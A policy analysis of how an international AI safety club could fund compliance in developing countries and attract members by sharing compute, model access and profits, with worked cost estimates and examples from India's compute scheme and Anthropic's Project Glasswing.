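
The ozone treaty lists the chemicals it controls, so an engineer can tell when a factory has stopped using one. AI has no such list, and the models that worry regulators change every few months. Adding chemicals has been slow even under the ozone treaty. By April 2026, almost ten years after the agreement to add HFCs, 19 of the treaty's 144 developing countries had not ratified it.

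A factory also converts only once, while an AI regulator has to pay salaries every year. The ozone fund has spent about $210 million on national institutions, only 5% of its total. The minimum grant for this purpose is $60,000 a year, which might pay for a small ozone office but would cover little of the cost of hiring AI engineers.

In the invented budget for a small deployer state, the proportions are reversed. Joining with role-based duties costs the state $2 million a year. Of this, $0.6 million is lost policy freedom, for which the state could hardly claim reimbursement. Of the remaining $1.4 million, $1.1 million goes on law, staff, information security and standards meetings, and $0.3 million on compliance by local firms.

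How the fund treated savings would decide whether the state gained from joining. Membership brings it better AI models worth $1 million a year. If the fund paid the whole $1.4 million, the state would end up $0.4 million a year better off than before the club existed (1 + 1.4 − 2). If the fund counted the better models as a saving and paid only $0.4 million, the state would be $0.6 million a year worse off. A refrigerator factory can show what it pays for gas, but a government would have to guess how much a better model was worth to its hospitals. It would have a reason to guess low, because a lower figure would mean a larger payment from the fund.

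AI donors also compete with each other more than ozone donors did. China's World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Competition might bring developing countries better offers, but a donor might also prefer to train officials on its own companies' models and leave them unable to judge anyone else's. A pooled fund with a board like the ozone fund's would limit this, though the United States and China might each refuse to pay into it if it could help the other's customers.

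### The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI

The largest plan is the Global Fund on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He set a target of $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" (UN News, 2026).

Contributions would be voluntary. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, governments asked Guterres in 2024 for "innovative voluntary financing options", with an emphasis on private companies and philanthropy. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several that he suggested in 2025: bonds, debt forgiveness in return for spending on AI capacity, contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, and joint funding with development banks.

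Some of these proposals would affect only the timing of the money. The bonds would raise cash early against donors' future pledges, so they would be worth little without them. The report also proposed grants that depend on results, which would discourage waste, but a country with no inspectors needs money before it can produce any results.

The fund still seems to be a proposal. In November 2026 a UN summit in Barbados called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the call but mentions no sums and no pledges to the fund. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

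If it paid only for compliance, $3 billion would be enough to give 100 small deployer states $1.4 million each a year for about 21 years. That would cost $140 million a year, close to the $120 million a year of new money that donors have just promised the ozone fund.

The same sum would buy very little computing power. At $30,000 a chip, the 40,000 chips in Cedar's data centre would cost $1.2 billion, not including the building or electricity. Governments and voters are also likely to find new computers more attractive than incident reporting. If one fund paid for both, regulators could easily get too little of the money.

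The ozone fund avoids this kind of competition because it serves a single treaty. The Global Environment Facility serves six conventions, according to EIA (2025). An AI safety club would be better off with its own compliance fund, even if the UN's fund succeeds.

### Where the money could come from

Contributions from frontier developer states would be the simplest source, since their companies create most of the danger and earn most of the profit. If members split the $140 million a year under the ozone fund's rules, which cap each country's share, the largest donor would pay at most $31 million. Shares based on frontier training would be fairer but riskier, because the United States might owe more than half and its departure could bankrupt the AI fund. A cap would make the AI fund less dependent on any one government if enough other rich countries joined.

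A levy on developers would not need new pledges every three years. Guterres pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. This is true only of the largest companies, with revenues above $300 billion, but the compliance fund would need far less than $3 billion. A levy of 0.05% on a company with $300 billion in revenue would raise $150 million a year.

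Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea already contribute to international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills, including the *Erika* spill. An AI safety club could similarly charge developers by the computing power they used for training, which their regulators would already be recording. Each developer's government would have to put the levy into law, so the club should make this a condition of membership for states with frontier developers.

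Levies can fail too. Governments intended the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, to get most of its money from a 2% share of certain carbon credits. When the price of those credits collapsed around 2012, the fund had to depend on donations. An AI levy based on computing power would be less exposed to falling prices than one based on revenue, but it would still raise less if developers trained fewer large models.

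Border charges are the least promising source of money for an AI fund. A club that relied on import bans would have no revenue to share, unlike the EU, which critics have long wanted to pass some of its carbon-charge revenue to poor exporters. Even if members replaced the bans with a 5% charge, they would need to import $2.8 billion of AI products a year from non-members to raise $140 million. The revenue would also fall each time another country joined, while the fund would have one more member to support. And if firms in poor non-member countries bore the charge, they would be funding regulators in poor member countries.

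### When the money does not arrive

Developing countries have good reason to distrust promises of aid. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and first reached that amount in 2022. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, the Adaptation Fund received pledges of $50.2 million, about a sixth of its annual target of at least $300 million, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026). More than half came from Spain. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing. Several of these countries would probably help found an AI safety club.

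The ozone treaty partly protects developing countries against this. Article 5 recognises that their ability to comply will depend on the money and technology that rich members provide. If a developing country has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot comply because that help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. Other members then cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until their next meeting has decided what to do, or for longer if the meeting agrees. The country's obligation stays in place during this time, whereas the trade agreement's category C delays the obligation until help arrives.

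Letting countries delay their obligations when funding is late works best for one-time costs. If the money for a factory's new equipment comes two years late, the factory can convert then. But if the money for Cedar's inspectors stops after two years, they will leave, and Cedar will have to train new ones when funding resumes.

An endowment would make salaries more secure. If investments earned 4% a year after inflation, $35 million would cover a deployer state's annual cost of $1.4 million indefinitely. Covering 100 such states would take $3.5 billion, slightly more than the UN's target. Donors rarely want to give so much at once, but a club could build the endowment from a levy over several years.

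The club could also delay trade restrictions on developing countries until its fund held enough to cover three years of their compliance costs, or $420 million for 100 deployer states. The ozone treaty's import ban, by contrast, took effect in January 1990, a year before its fund began work. Members that wanted the restrictions would then have a reason to pay into the AI fund. Members that did not want them could delay them by withholding contributions, though the club could let other members make up the difference.

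## Sharing computing power as a reason to join

A fund for inspectors only covers a cost that the club creates. To make membership attractive, founders would also have to offer something that governments already want. Computing power, or compute, is an obvious candidate, because researchers, start-ups and hospitals need it to train and run AI models.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, give several reasons why compute is suitable for sharing. It is flexible, since the same chips can train a Swahili speech model one week and run a crop-disease model the next. A donor can ship the chips or give access to them over the cloud, and can later expand, reduce or end that access. Compute is also easy to measure. If a club promises a million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), an auditor can check whether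 it delivered them, which is harder with a promise of "capacity building". The club would have to specify the type of chip, though, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one.

### Why poor countries have so little

*How to bridge the global AI divide* (Signé, 2026) reports that Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of the world's AI compute. They have about 27% of its people, so their compute per person is about a twelfth of that in the rest of the world. UNDP reported in 2024 that only about 5% of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed, citing a survey by Zindi, an African network of data scientists.

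Wealth does not fully explain where computing power is located. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that Italy and Australia had no publicly known major ones. But Italian researchers can afford to rent chips abroad. Servers cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the price of an AI data centre, so cheap land and labour save a poor country little.

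### Three ways to share compute

| | Pooled facility | Cloud credits | Chips on the member's soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Richer members, through the club | A donor or the cloud company | A donor, a lender or the state itself |
| Who controls it | A board of members | The cloud company | The owner, under local law |
| What it suits | Research teams and regulators with occasional large jobs | Start-ups and first experiments | Sensitive data and steady use |
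| How a donor withdraws it | By a vote of the board | By closing an account, within minutes | By stopping repairs, updates and replacements, while the existing chips keep working |

In a pooled facility, members pay for one data centre and share its computing time, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN. A university team describes its project, a panel scores the application, and the operator opens an account with a fixed number of computing hours. Any hours the team has not used after, say, three months go back into the pool.

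Who benefits from shared computing power depends on how the club allocates it. EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing programme, gives states time broadly in proportion to what they paid. Under that rule, a poor member would get nothing. Choosing projects purely on merit would favour countries that already have strong universities. A club could split the computing time, giving perhaps half to the best projects, 40% to member countries in equal shares and 10% to regulators that need to test a model.

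Cloud credits are vouchers that a researcher spends with a cloud company. A donor can issue them in days without building anything. Dennis and colleagues distinguish credits for bare hardware, which suit experts, from credits for ready-made tools, which suit a small team building an application.

But a voucher does not guarantee that chips will be available. Early-stage Indian start-ups often get enough free credits for their first year, yet chip deliveries can take three to four months, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). The spot rent for Nvidia's B200 chip also rose 28% between May and November 2026, according to data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, so a voucher for a fixed number of dollars would have bought over a fifth fewer hours in November than in May. A club should therefore promise reserved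 hours instead of dollars.

The third form, which is the slowest to arrange, puts the chips in the member's own country, which then takes on a compute host's duties. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that a one-year delay would cost an American site more than if its electricity price doubled. Cedar, the imaginary poor country with cheap hydropower, might therefore attract more investors with a quick grid connection than with a low electricity price.

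### What 1,000 chips cost for a year

Suppose a club wants 1,000 B200 chips for its poorer members. The estimate below for owning them uses the middle of the cost ranges that Manish Gangwar of the Indian School of Business gave in Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* (2026), converted at ₹90 to the dollar. All other figures are assumptions, including the rent and the power draw (1.8 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server, plus 40% for cooling).

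| Annual cost | Rented | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at $5 per chip-hour | $43.8m | – |
| Servers and networking ($50m over five years) | – | $10.0m |
| Building, power and cooling equipment ($15.5m over 15 years) | – | $1.0m |
| Interest at 8% | – | $2.6m |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | In the rent | $2.2m |
| Repairs and spare parts | In the rent | $2.0m |
| Staff at $60,000 each (5 if rented, 20 if owned) | $0.3m | $1.2m |
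| **Total** | **$44.1m** | **$19.0m** |

Owning looks much cheaper, but the club has to pay $65.5 million before anyone can use a chip. The price may be higher, because a small site needs its own grid connection and backup power. Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026) reports the Indian company Yotta's $7.5 billion plan for 95,000 chips, which works out at about $79,000 a chip.

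An owner also pays for chips while they sit idle. If the club could rent chips by the hour, and only when someone needed them, renting would be cheaper than buying whenever the chips were in use less than about 43% of the time.

If fully used, the 1,000 chips would provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, enough for 500 researchers to have two chips each, day and night. Using all the chips for one job, the club would need about eight months to train a model with as much computing as GPT-4, and more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

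If a hundred small deployer states shared the pool equally, each would get 87,600 chip-hours, worth $438,000 at the assumed rent. Even with role-based duties, the imaginary deployer state is $1 million a year worse off as a member than it was before the club. The compute would offset less than half of that loss, and only if the state used every hour and valued it at the full market price.

### India's subsidised chips

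In March 2024, India's government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission, of which subsidised compute is a central part. By March 2026 the scheme had 38,231 chips available, according to IANS (2026). The advertised price is around ₹65 (72 cents) an hour, though the newer chips used for training cost more.

Private cloud companies own most of these chips and offer them to the scheme, and the government reportedly pays about 40% of an approved user's bill. The headline number is therefore how many chips companies have offered. veda.ng tracks the scheme's progress through parliamentary answers and press reports. By February 2026 the agency in charge had received ₹401 crore, under 4% of the approved budget. A letter to the cloud companies, reported by The Economic Times, put the number of chips committed at 33,099. The agency had assigned 12,638 of these to users,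 who were using 7,418, or 22% of the chips committed.

In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the scheme had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The scheme's chips could supply that many in ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest grants, since one company, Sarvam AI, reportedly got 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours.

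In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), a senior official said, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs [AI chips] in India right now." That same month, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay complained that the company could not get enough GPUs. Both may be right, because a company that wants its own chips immediately gains little from a scheme with an application process. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, had also warned in 2025 that the scheme's eligibility rules would leave capacity idle.

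If a club's 1,000 chips were busy only 22% of the time, renting by the hour would cost about $10 million a year, compared with $19 million for owning. The deployer state's share would be worth less than $100,000.

India's response is to buy five years of time on 10,000 more chips and allocate it as people apply. At ₹168 an hour, the official's example price, this would cost about ₹7,400 crore, or 71% of the Mission's whole budget. The cloud companies would have a guaranteed customer, but the government would pay for any hours that went unused. The government also plans to encourage the companies to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. A club could buy some of that time for its poorer members much sooner than it could build a data centre.

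### Offers from abroad

Most international offers are still plans. The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI would include affordable computing power, but it has not started. A declaration at a Kigali summit in April 2025 called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would depend on money from governments, companies and foundations. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and later 9,000 more across the continent. It rents out its chips, so a university without a grant would still have to pay.

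In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. At the prices above, that would pay for about 15,000 chips if all of it went on data centres, but the money is also meant for other things. In May 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed terms for a large computing cluster in India that would operate under Indian rules, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Compute as Statecraft* (2026).

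The United States mainly offers to sell its AI technology. Its AI export programme, which began with an executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and software, with help from government lenders. China is courting developing countries with training and infrastructure, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026), a report from Shanghai that gives no number of chips.

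Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are giving developing countries new choices. A club would therefore have to offer more to attract them. For example, a government would find a pool of 1,000 chips less attractive if Abu Dhabi had already offered it 2,000 with fewer conditions.

### Safety conditions on shared compute

Granting compute lets the club oversee how it is used. Before opening an account, the operator can check who the applicant is and what the project is for. While the project runs, the operator can record how many chips the team uses and for how long, without reading the team's data. The club can also require teams to report serious incidents, protect any dangerous model from theft and not share their accounts. If a team breaks the rules, the operator can suspend its account, which is far easier than recovering chips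 from another country.

A limit on hours would not be enough to keep the pool safe. The average Indian grant is about 39,000 chip-hours, or roughly 1.4 × 10^23 operations on B200s. That is tiny for a general-purpose model, but a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23. An average grant could therefore be enough to train a biology model above that threshold. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes even less computing power. The panel could not rely on the size of a request to judge its risk, and would need someone who could recognise a worrying biology project.

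Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing could intensify competition between developers and make AI development less safe. A pool of 1,000 chips would have little direct effect on that competition, since xAI's Memphis site alone began with about 100,000. Competition between donors is a more realistic danger. If the United States and China each wanted the same country as a partner, either might drop its customer checks to make its offer more attractive. A club could guard against this among its members by requiring the same minimum checks for every grant, but it couldn't control an outsider's offer.

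### Does monitoring defeat the purpose?

Many governments want computing power so that they depend less on foreign companies. If a foreign operator decides which projects are acceptable and records how each one runs, these governments may feel that they have exchanged one form of dependence for another. A health ministry might hesitate to train a model on patient records in a data centre abroad. A researcher who studies mining companies from a donor country might worry about who will read the application.

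Dependence also grows with use. GovCIO Media's opinion article *How International Partners Might Drive US AI Development* argues that a country will find it much harder to switch to a competitor once it has built its data centres around American cloud software and trained its models on American chips. Some in Washington see this as an advantage. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends building governance rules and technical safeguards into AI infrastructure abroad to influence international rules.

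The objection is serious, but the loss of control from a grant is easy to overstate. A Kenyan laboratory that rents computing power from Amazon has already accepted an American company's terms and given it billing records. A club's customer checks would add to these requirements, but the laboratory would also get computing power it could not afford before. Putting the chips in Nairobi would reduce the dependence but not end it, because the owner would still need spare parts and software updates from abroad.

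How much freedom a member keeps depends largely on who checks its use of the computing power. In a pooled facility, a board on which recipient countries had half the votes could write the rules, publish them and hear appeals. It could limit monitoring to identity, purpose and usage, and keep the records from donor governments. With cloud credits, a company subject to one government's laws would make most of these decisions, and that government could pressure members by threatening to withdraw access.

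### Electricity, connections and people

Some countries might gain more from power lines than from chips. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles to using AI. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. The World Bank paper recommends cheap AI tools for specific tasks in local languages over attempts to build frontier models.

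Kapur and Rosenberg reach a similar conclusion in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a report for the think tank New America that draws on interviews, surveys and case studies in developing countries. They find that whether people adopt an AI tool depends more on how well it fits existing work and institutions than on how capable the model is. Nurses who have no time to type in symptoms won't use a diagnostic tool, however much computing power is available to run it. This is good evidence about why tools fail in clinics and offices, but weaker evidence about what holds back research, because a study of failed tools leaves out teams that never got enough computing power to build a model.

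Electricity limits some forms of sharing much more than others. A researcher in Malawi can use chips in Mumbai with a laptop and a tolerable internet connection, so a poor local grid matters less for cloud credits or a pool, but a great deal for a local data centre. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1,000 megawatts, more than 40% of the country's peak demand. Even rich companies have this problem, and power shortages have left billions of dollars' worth of chips idle, according to Business Standard's *What are dark GPUs* (2026).

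Skilled people are harder to supply from a distance than computing power. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that, as of 2022, only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Better computers might persuade some to stay, but they would not close the pay gap with jobs abroad.

More chips also won't fix a shortage of data. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that compute takes over 40% of the Mission's budget even though it gets cheaper without public help. Compute rents have risen this year, but Sahdev still has a point about priorities, because foreign companies have a strong incentive to make more chips and much less incentive to record India's smaller languages.

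A club could let each member take its share as computing time or as the equivalent in money. A university in Nairobi with trained staff and a good connection would probably want the computing time. Fiji's health ministry might prefer the money, to spend on internet links for its clinics.

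## Sharing models and profits as a reason to join

A country that received computing time or money from a club would still depend on a few companies, mostly American, for the most capable AI models. A club could also offer access to those models, or a share of the profits from them. In return, members would accept some restraint. For example, a member that hosts computing facilities would turn away an unlicensed developer even if the developer offered to pay well.

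### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from reaching states that did not have it. Many of those states, including some that were close to being able to build a bomb, objected to a treaty that let five countries keep theirs and gave everyone else nothing. The superpowers revised the draft, and Article IV of the final text promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

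Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that this promise was essential to getting the treaty accepted. They also cite Swango (2014), who disagrees and points out that the United States had not committed to helping states that signed and was willing to help some that did not.

Evidence on the results of sharing nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow as evidence that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that states that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of receiving peaceful nuclear technology persuaded some states to join, particularly after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require membership.

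Neither effect is easy to isolate. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing the treaty. A country under American protection also has less need for its own weapons. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but the treaty isn't the only reason so few do.

The suppliers also made an exception for India in 2008, agreeing to sell it civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the NPT. Members of an AI safety club could be tempted to make similar exceptions for any large market outside it, and each exception would make membership less valuable to the countries that had accepted its duties.

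The comparison between the NPT and an AI club is weakest on the points that matter most to poor countries. Under the NPT, states agreed to give up a weapon that some of them could have built. Most developing countries have no frontier AI programme to give up, so joining a club would mainly mean agreeing to regulate AI. Uranium for a power station also needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, while an AI model that helps a hospital write software may also be able to help a criminal attack a hospital.

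### When sharing knowledge calms a race

Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model of a similar bargain between two states, a leader in AI and a laggard. In each round:

1. Both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both of them.
2. If a discovery takes either state past an unknown threshold, it has "transformative AI" and the race is over. The winner gains in every later round, and the loser pays a cost.
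3. Otherwise, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. In one example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that has it alone. If two states have it, each gets 0.45. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a round and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either cheats, the race resumes.

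Whether the bargain holds depends largely on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In the example, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would do research however far behind it was. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far behind will give up or accept a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal is possible however large or small the gap.

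High stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader refused to share however large its lead, because it had less to lose from a race.

Sharing can also start a race. If the leader in the example gave away one discovery too many, the gap would shrink from two to one and the laggard would start racing. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping such a laggard catch up could therefore make both states less safe.

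The model also shows why a leader's promise of money may be worth less than shared knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. In some cases, however, only payments work.

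These results come from a hypothetical contest with invented values, and nobody can count real AI discoveries that precisely. But they suggest that the leading country has little reason to share with poor ones. Fiji is not going to overtake the United States, so an American government worried only about losing a race has no reason to offer Fiji anything. The leader's other motive for sharing, avoiding accidents elsewhere, is also weak when the other country trains no advanced models.

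In the nuclear negotiations, the states closest to a bomb had the most bargaining power, but Article IV applies to every member, including those that could never have built one. This suggests that developing countries would probably get more from an AI safety club if they negotiated alongside stronger states and insisted on the same access for all members.

### Cheap models and the redundancy objection

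The simplest AI benefit to share is access to a model, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to it on the developer's servers. Rich members could subsidise this access, as donors do for vaccines, or companies could charge less in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries.

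Dennis and colleagues raise the objection that such help may be redundant, because markets may spread AI's benefits anyway. When they wrote, no leading developer varied its prices with local incomes. But in August 2025 OpenAI introduced a ₹399 plan in India to attract customers, without needing a treaty to do so. The plan was less than a quarter of the price of Plus, and that November OpenAI began offering it free for a year.

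The prices software developers pay to use AI models have fallen too. Dennis and colleagues' example was a month's use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and a million of output. The table compares it with two models at late-2025 list prices, using the same income figures for all three. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

| Model | Cost of the same monthly use | Share of monthly GDP per person, India | Share of monthly GDP per person, Ethiopia |
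|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $18.00 | 9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.70 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The fall in price is a little smaller than it looks, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If DeepSeek's model wrote five times as much, the month's use would cost $2.38, still about 1% of monthly GDP per person in India. Lower prices don't help people without electricity or a phone.

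The redundancy objection is therefore mostly right for everyday models. A clinic in Addis Ababa that can already buy a good model for a few dollars gains little from a club that offers it the same model.

The objection is much weaker for models that developers do not sell to everyone. Leicht argues that cost and security will soon limit access to frontier AI, and cites the release of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence.

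### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones.

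Indian institutions soon asked to be included. The payments companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs pressed for early access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that the software industry association Nasscom asked to join Glasswing and that the government sought access for Indian companies. Manikandan and Gopakumar of Reuters add the National Payments Corporation of India and a few banks to the list. One obstacle was that Mythos ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, while India's central bank requires companies to keep payment data in India.

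On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Business Today (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of those countries. India is the only developing country on the list, and none of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic did not name the Indian organisations, according to NDTV. South Africa could at least expect some information because it belongs to the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities that Anthropic planned to brief, according to TechCentral. But a briefing would not let South African banks test their own software.

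Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but few countries have that many people. An attack could stop every payment in Malawi and still affect far fewer.

African countries have reason to want such tools. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) discusses an Anthropic report on people who used Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. Its case studies include Kenya, Mali, Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

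### What early access would be worth

Countries outside Glasswing still benefited from it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a partner repairs a widely used program, a bank in Lilongwe can install the update whether or not Malawi has joined a club. Membership would add protection only for software that no partner checks, such as a national tax system.

Suppose the imaginary small deployer state has a 10% chance each year of an attack on such systems that would cost it $50 million. If early access cut the chance to 6%, the state would save an average of $2 million a year. Membership with role-based duties and no other support left the state $1 million a year worse off than before the club, so adding early access would leave it $1 million a year better off.

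That assumes the state can fix the flaws the model finds. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, although the model can help write the fixes. If the state's few engineers could get only a quarter of the benefit, early access would be worth $500,000 a year and membership would still leave the state worse off. A club should therefore offer engineers along with the model.

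The advantage of having a particular model early may also be short-lived, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Those months matter because attackers would get the models too, but a country would be unwise to accept permanent duties in return for one model. It should ask for early defensive access to each new generation.

The Mythos release therefore gives India a plausible reason to value membership, since India asked for access and has many engineers. But it also shows that India could get access without a club. A club's offer could be worth more to a small country that cannot attract a developer's attention or make many repairs alone, but only if it included both access and help with repairs.

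### Shares of the profits

Money is more flexible than a model. A government could spend it on AI, on clinics or on the regulator that the club requires.

The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019), under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Companies might agree because they would probably never have to pay. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $1.2 trillion.

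A share of revenue would pay out sooner than a share of profit, which would bring in nothing in a year when the company made a loss. If a leading developer had revenue of $68 billion a year, one percent would be $680 million.

| How a fund might divide $680 million a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equally among everyone in the world | 8 cents per person |
| Equally among people in low- and middle-income countries | 10 cents per person |
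| Equally among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty | 97 cents per person |
| Equally among 130 developing countries | $5.2 million per country |

This is too little to matter as a direct cash transfer, and the cost of sending it might use up most of the money, but it could be a substantial reason for a small state to join. The imaginary deployer state has a million people and loses $1 million by joining. If the fund paid developing countries by population, the state would get $100,000 a year, a tenth of that loss. If each country got an equal share, it would get $5.2 million, which would more than cover the loss. India would prefer payment by population, which would give it about $146 million.

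An international fund could also own shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a public body that would buy shares across the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. The fund would grow with the industry, so it would have the most to distribute if AI companies took over work that people in poor countries now do. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, which would make a 1% stake worth about $9.7 billion. Selling 3% of that stake each year would raise about $290 million, even if the company paid no dividends.

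But somebody would have to buy the stake or persuade the company to give it away. A club-owned fund would also profit when the companies its members regulate did well, so members might be reluctant to stop a dangerous but lucrative model. Independent managers and a broad mix of shares would reduce this conflict of interest.

Governments could instead tax AI companies and pass some of the money on as aid. This would need no new institution, but voters may object. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

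### Promises that are hard to enforce

Companies have also abandoned plans to share profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to send anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor was likely to reach it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* identifies two conditions for such a commitment to work: firms must want to sign regardless of who else has signed, and they must trust one another to pay. A club could make these conditions easier to meet by requiring every member with frontier developers to write the payments into law, though a legislature could later repeal that law.

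Access to a model can disappear even faster. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users in time. According to Lakshmi T., the models stayed off for almost three weeks. Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview, were not affected.

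Customers abroad had done nothing wrong, and Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. A club contract with Anthropic would not have protected their access, because the order came from the company's government. Nine days earlier, Chatham House had warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

Indian officials had already pushed for Claude to run on servers in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reports that Anthropic now offers three of its models that way. Local servers help meet India's data rules, but they would not have protected Indian users from the June order, which applied to foreigners wherever they were.

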